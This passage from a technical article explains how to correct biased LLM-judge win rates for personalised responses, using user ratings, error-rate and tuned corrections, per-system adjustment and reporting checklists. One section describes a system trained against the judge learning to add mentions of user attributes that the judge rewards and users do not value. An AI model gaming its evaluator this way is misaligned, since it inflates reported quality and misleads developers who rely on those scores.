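These margins also assume that the 200 ratings are independent. If some users gave more than one, the evaluator can draw whole users at random with replacement, recalculate the estimate, repeat this many times, and set the margin from the spread of the results. With few users, the resulting interval may still be too narrow. Arawjo found that most such resampling methods produced overconfident intervals with fewer than 100 items.

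### Correcting from the judge's error rates

An older approach, the Rogan–Gladen correction, comes from medical testing. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. It uses two rates from the rated sample. Sensitivity is how often the judge picks the personalised response when the user does, here 95/110 = 0.864. Specificity is how often it picks the generic response when the user does, here 45/90 = 0.5. The corrected win rate is

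(J_large + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which gives 0.18/0.364 = 49.5%. The margin of error is 17.7 points, before a small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues add.

The margin is wide because dividing by 0.364 multiplies every sampling error by 2.75. The error-rate correction gives the same result as the tuned formula with a weight of 2.75, and all the methods that use the ratings differ only in this weight.

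| Method | Weight on the judge | Win rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | – | 68.0% | ±2.0 |
| User ratings alone | 0 | 55.0% | ±6.9 |
| Tuned correction | 0.39 | 54.2% | ±6.4 |
| Plain correction | 1 | 53.0% | ±7.6 |
| Error-rate correction | 2.75 | 49.5% | ±17.7 |

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that for two-way choices the tuned correction is the most precise in large samples, followed by the plain correction and then the error-rate correction. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In each of 1,000 trials, they treated a random tenth of the votes (41 to 49 comparisons) as known.

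In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true win rate. The corrected intervals contained it about 90% of the time or more. Their average width was 27–30 points with the tuned correction, 35–44 with the plain one and 76–96 with the error-rate one. The ordinary formula, applied to the known votes alone, would give a width of about 23–26 points. So the tuned correction removed the bias, but with so few votes it doesn't seem to have added any precision.

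Lee and colleagues show that the error-rate correction beats human ratings alone only if the judge is accurate enough. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

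The advantage of the error-rate correction is that it can give the right win rate even if the rated sample contains more users who like personalisation than the full set does, provided that the judge's two error rates are the same in both. Equal error rates are more plausible for some tasks than others. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviewers of a paper were similar, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The paper acknowledges that its correction assumes constant rates across all 65,704 pairs. For persona fit, the judge's error rates probably change with how often a response mentions the user's attributes, and some systems mention them more often than others.

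### Why each system needs its own correction

Suppose the system in the example, P, often mentions the user's job and hobbies, while a rival, Q, rarely does. The judge gives P a win rate of 68% and Q a win rate of 64%, each against its own generic responses. User ratings show that the judge overstates P's win rate by 15 points and Q's by 5.

| System | Judge alone | Average correction of 10 points | Separate corrections |
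|---|---|---|---|
| P | 68% | 58% | 53% |
| Q | 64% | 54% | 59% |

The average correction subtracts the same amount from both systems' scores, so P stays ahead of Q. Correcting each system separately puts Q ahead. Using one sensitivity and specificity for both systems also keeps P ahead, because the system with the higher judge score always gets the higher corrected score.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which using the same error-rate correction for two models made the error worse. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Separate tuned corrections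 put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points (95% interval 5.9 to 23.7). Separate correction is much safer, but it can't fully make up for a judge this inaccurate.

LLM judges' scores can still need a separate correction for each topic even when they agree well with human ratings. Arawjo had six LLM judges score 860 essays on four topics. On a sample of the essays, the judges' average score agreed with human ratings with a weighted kappa of 0.66. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but human ratings of the full set did not (p = 0.47). The judges overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06. After a correction using 30 human ratings per topic, the false difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

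In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small difference in bias becomes statistically significant when the judge's scores have little random noise.

A correction can also reveal a gain that the judge missed. Arawjo simulated a judge that rewards length and a new prompt that makes text shorter but 1.5 points better (out of 25). The judge scored the new version 0.08 points lower. The correction used 15 human ratings per version and didn't require knowing that the judge rewarded length. It estimated a gain of 1.43 points (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32).

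#### Spending ratings across several systems

Correcting each system's score separately requires user ratings for every system. Q's 6-point lead over P is also uncertain. If each plain-corrected win rate has a margin of error of 7.6 points and the two samples are independent, the difference has a margin of error of about 11 points. Having the same users rate both systems on the same questions usually reduces this margin, because some of the variation between users and questions cancels out.

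A team comparing many systems may want to collect most of its ratings on the pairs that are closest in quality. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the tuned correction to this case. It estimates a separate weight for each pair of models and divides each human rating's contribution by the probability of choosing that pair. A rating from a pair that had a 10% chance of being chosen thus counts five times as much as one from a pair that had a 50% chance, which stops the most frequently chosen pairs from dominating the ranking. The paper also proves that, unless the judge is perfect, the evaluator must keep sampling every pair at random some of the time.

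### Why training makes the old correction invalid

The basic method of Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues requires the rated and unrated responses to come from the same population. Training a system against the judge breaks this assumption, because the system learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, including things users don't value. In the experiments that led to Critique-Post-Edit, for example, the system learned to add notes naming the user's attributes.

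Suppose P's developers train it on the judge's verdicts and its win rate with the judge rises from 68% to 80%. The old 15-point correction would give 65%, an apparent improvement of 12 points over the earlier 53%. But if P has only learned to mention the persona more often, users may still prefer its personalised responses 53% of the time. The judge would then overstate the win rate by 27 points, and the developers could detect this only by collecting user ratings of the new responses.

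Fiedler notes that an evaluator who changes the judge can reuse the existing user ratings by running the new judge on the same responses. This doesn't hold if the team used those ratings to train the judge or adjust its prompt, because the judge would then make fewer errors on those responses than on others. Arawjo recommends using separate ratings for tuning and correction, and counts even informal changes to the prompt as tuning.

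### What to report

Arawjo and Fiedler both provide reporting checklists for LLM judges in general. For persona fit, a report should include the following.

- The judge's exact model version and prompt, whether it saw both response orders, and how the analysis counts ties and inconsistent verdicts.
- The source of the persona, any model that summarised it, and whether users corrected it.
- The no-persona baseline, next to the judge's accuracy with the right persona and with another user's.
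- The result of each bias test (attribute mentions, warmth and familiarity, agreement, length and family preference), including tests that found no bias.
- Agreement with users for each system, with kappa, r², sensitivity, specificity and the accuracy of always guessing the more common choice. The report should also give the number of users and ratings, how the evaluator selected them, and whether they rated the system's current version.
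- The corrected personalisation gain for each system, with its interval, the correction method and the uncorrected figure. In the example, this would be "54.2% wins against the generic response (95% interval 47.8% to 60.6%), tuned correction with 200 user ratings; judge alone, 68%".
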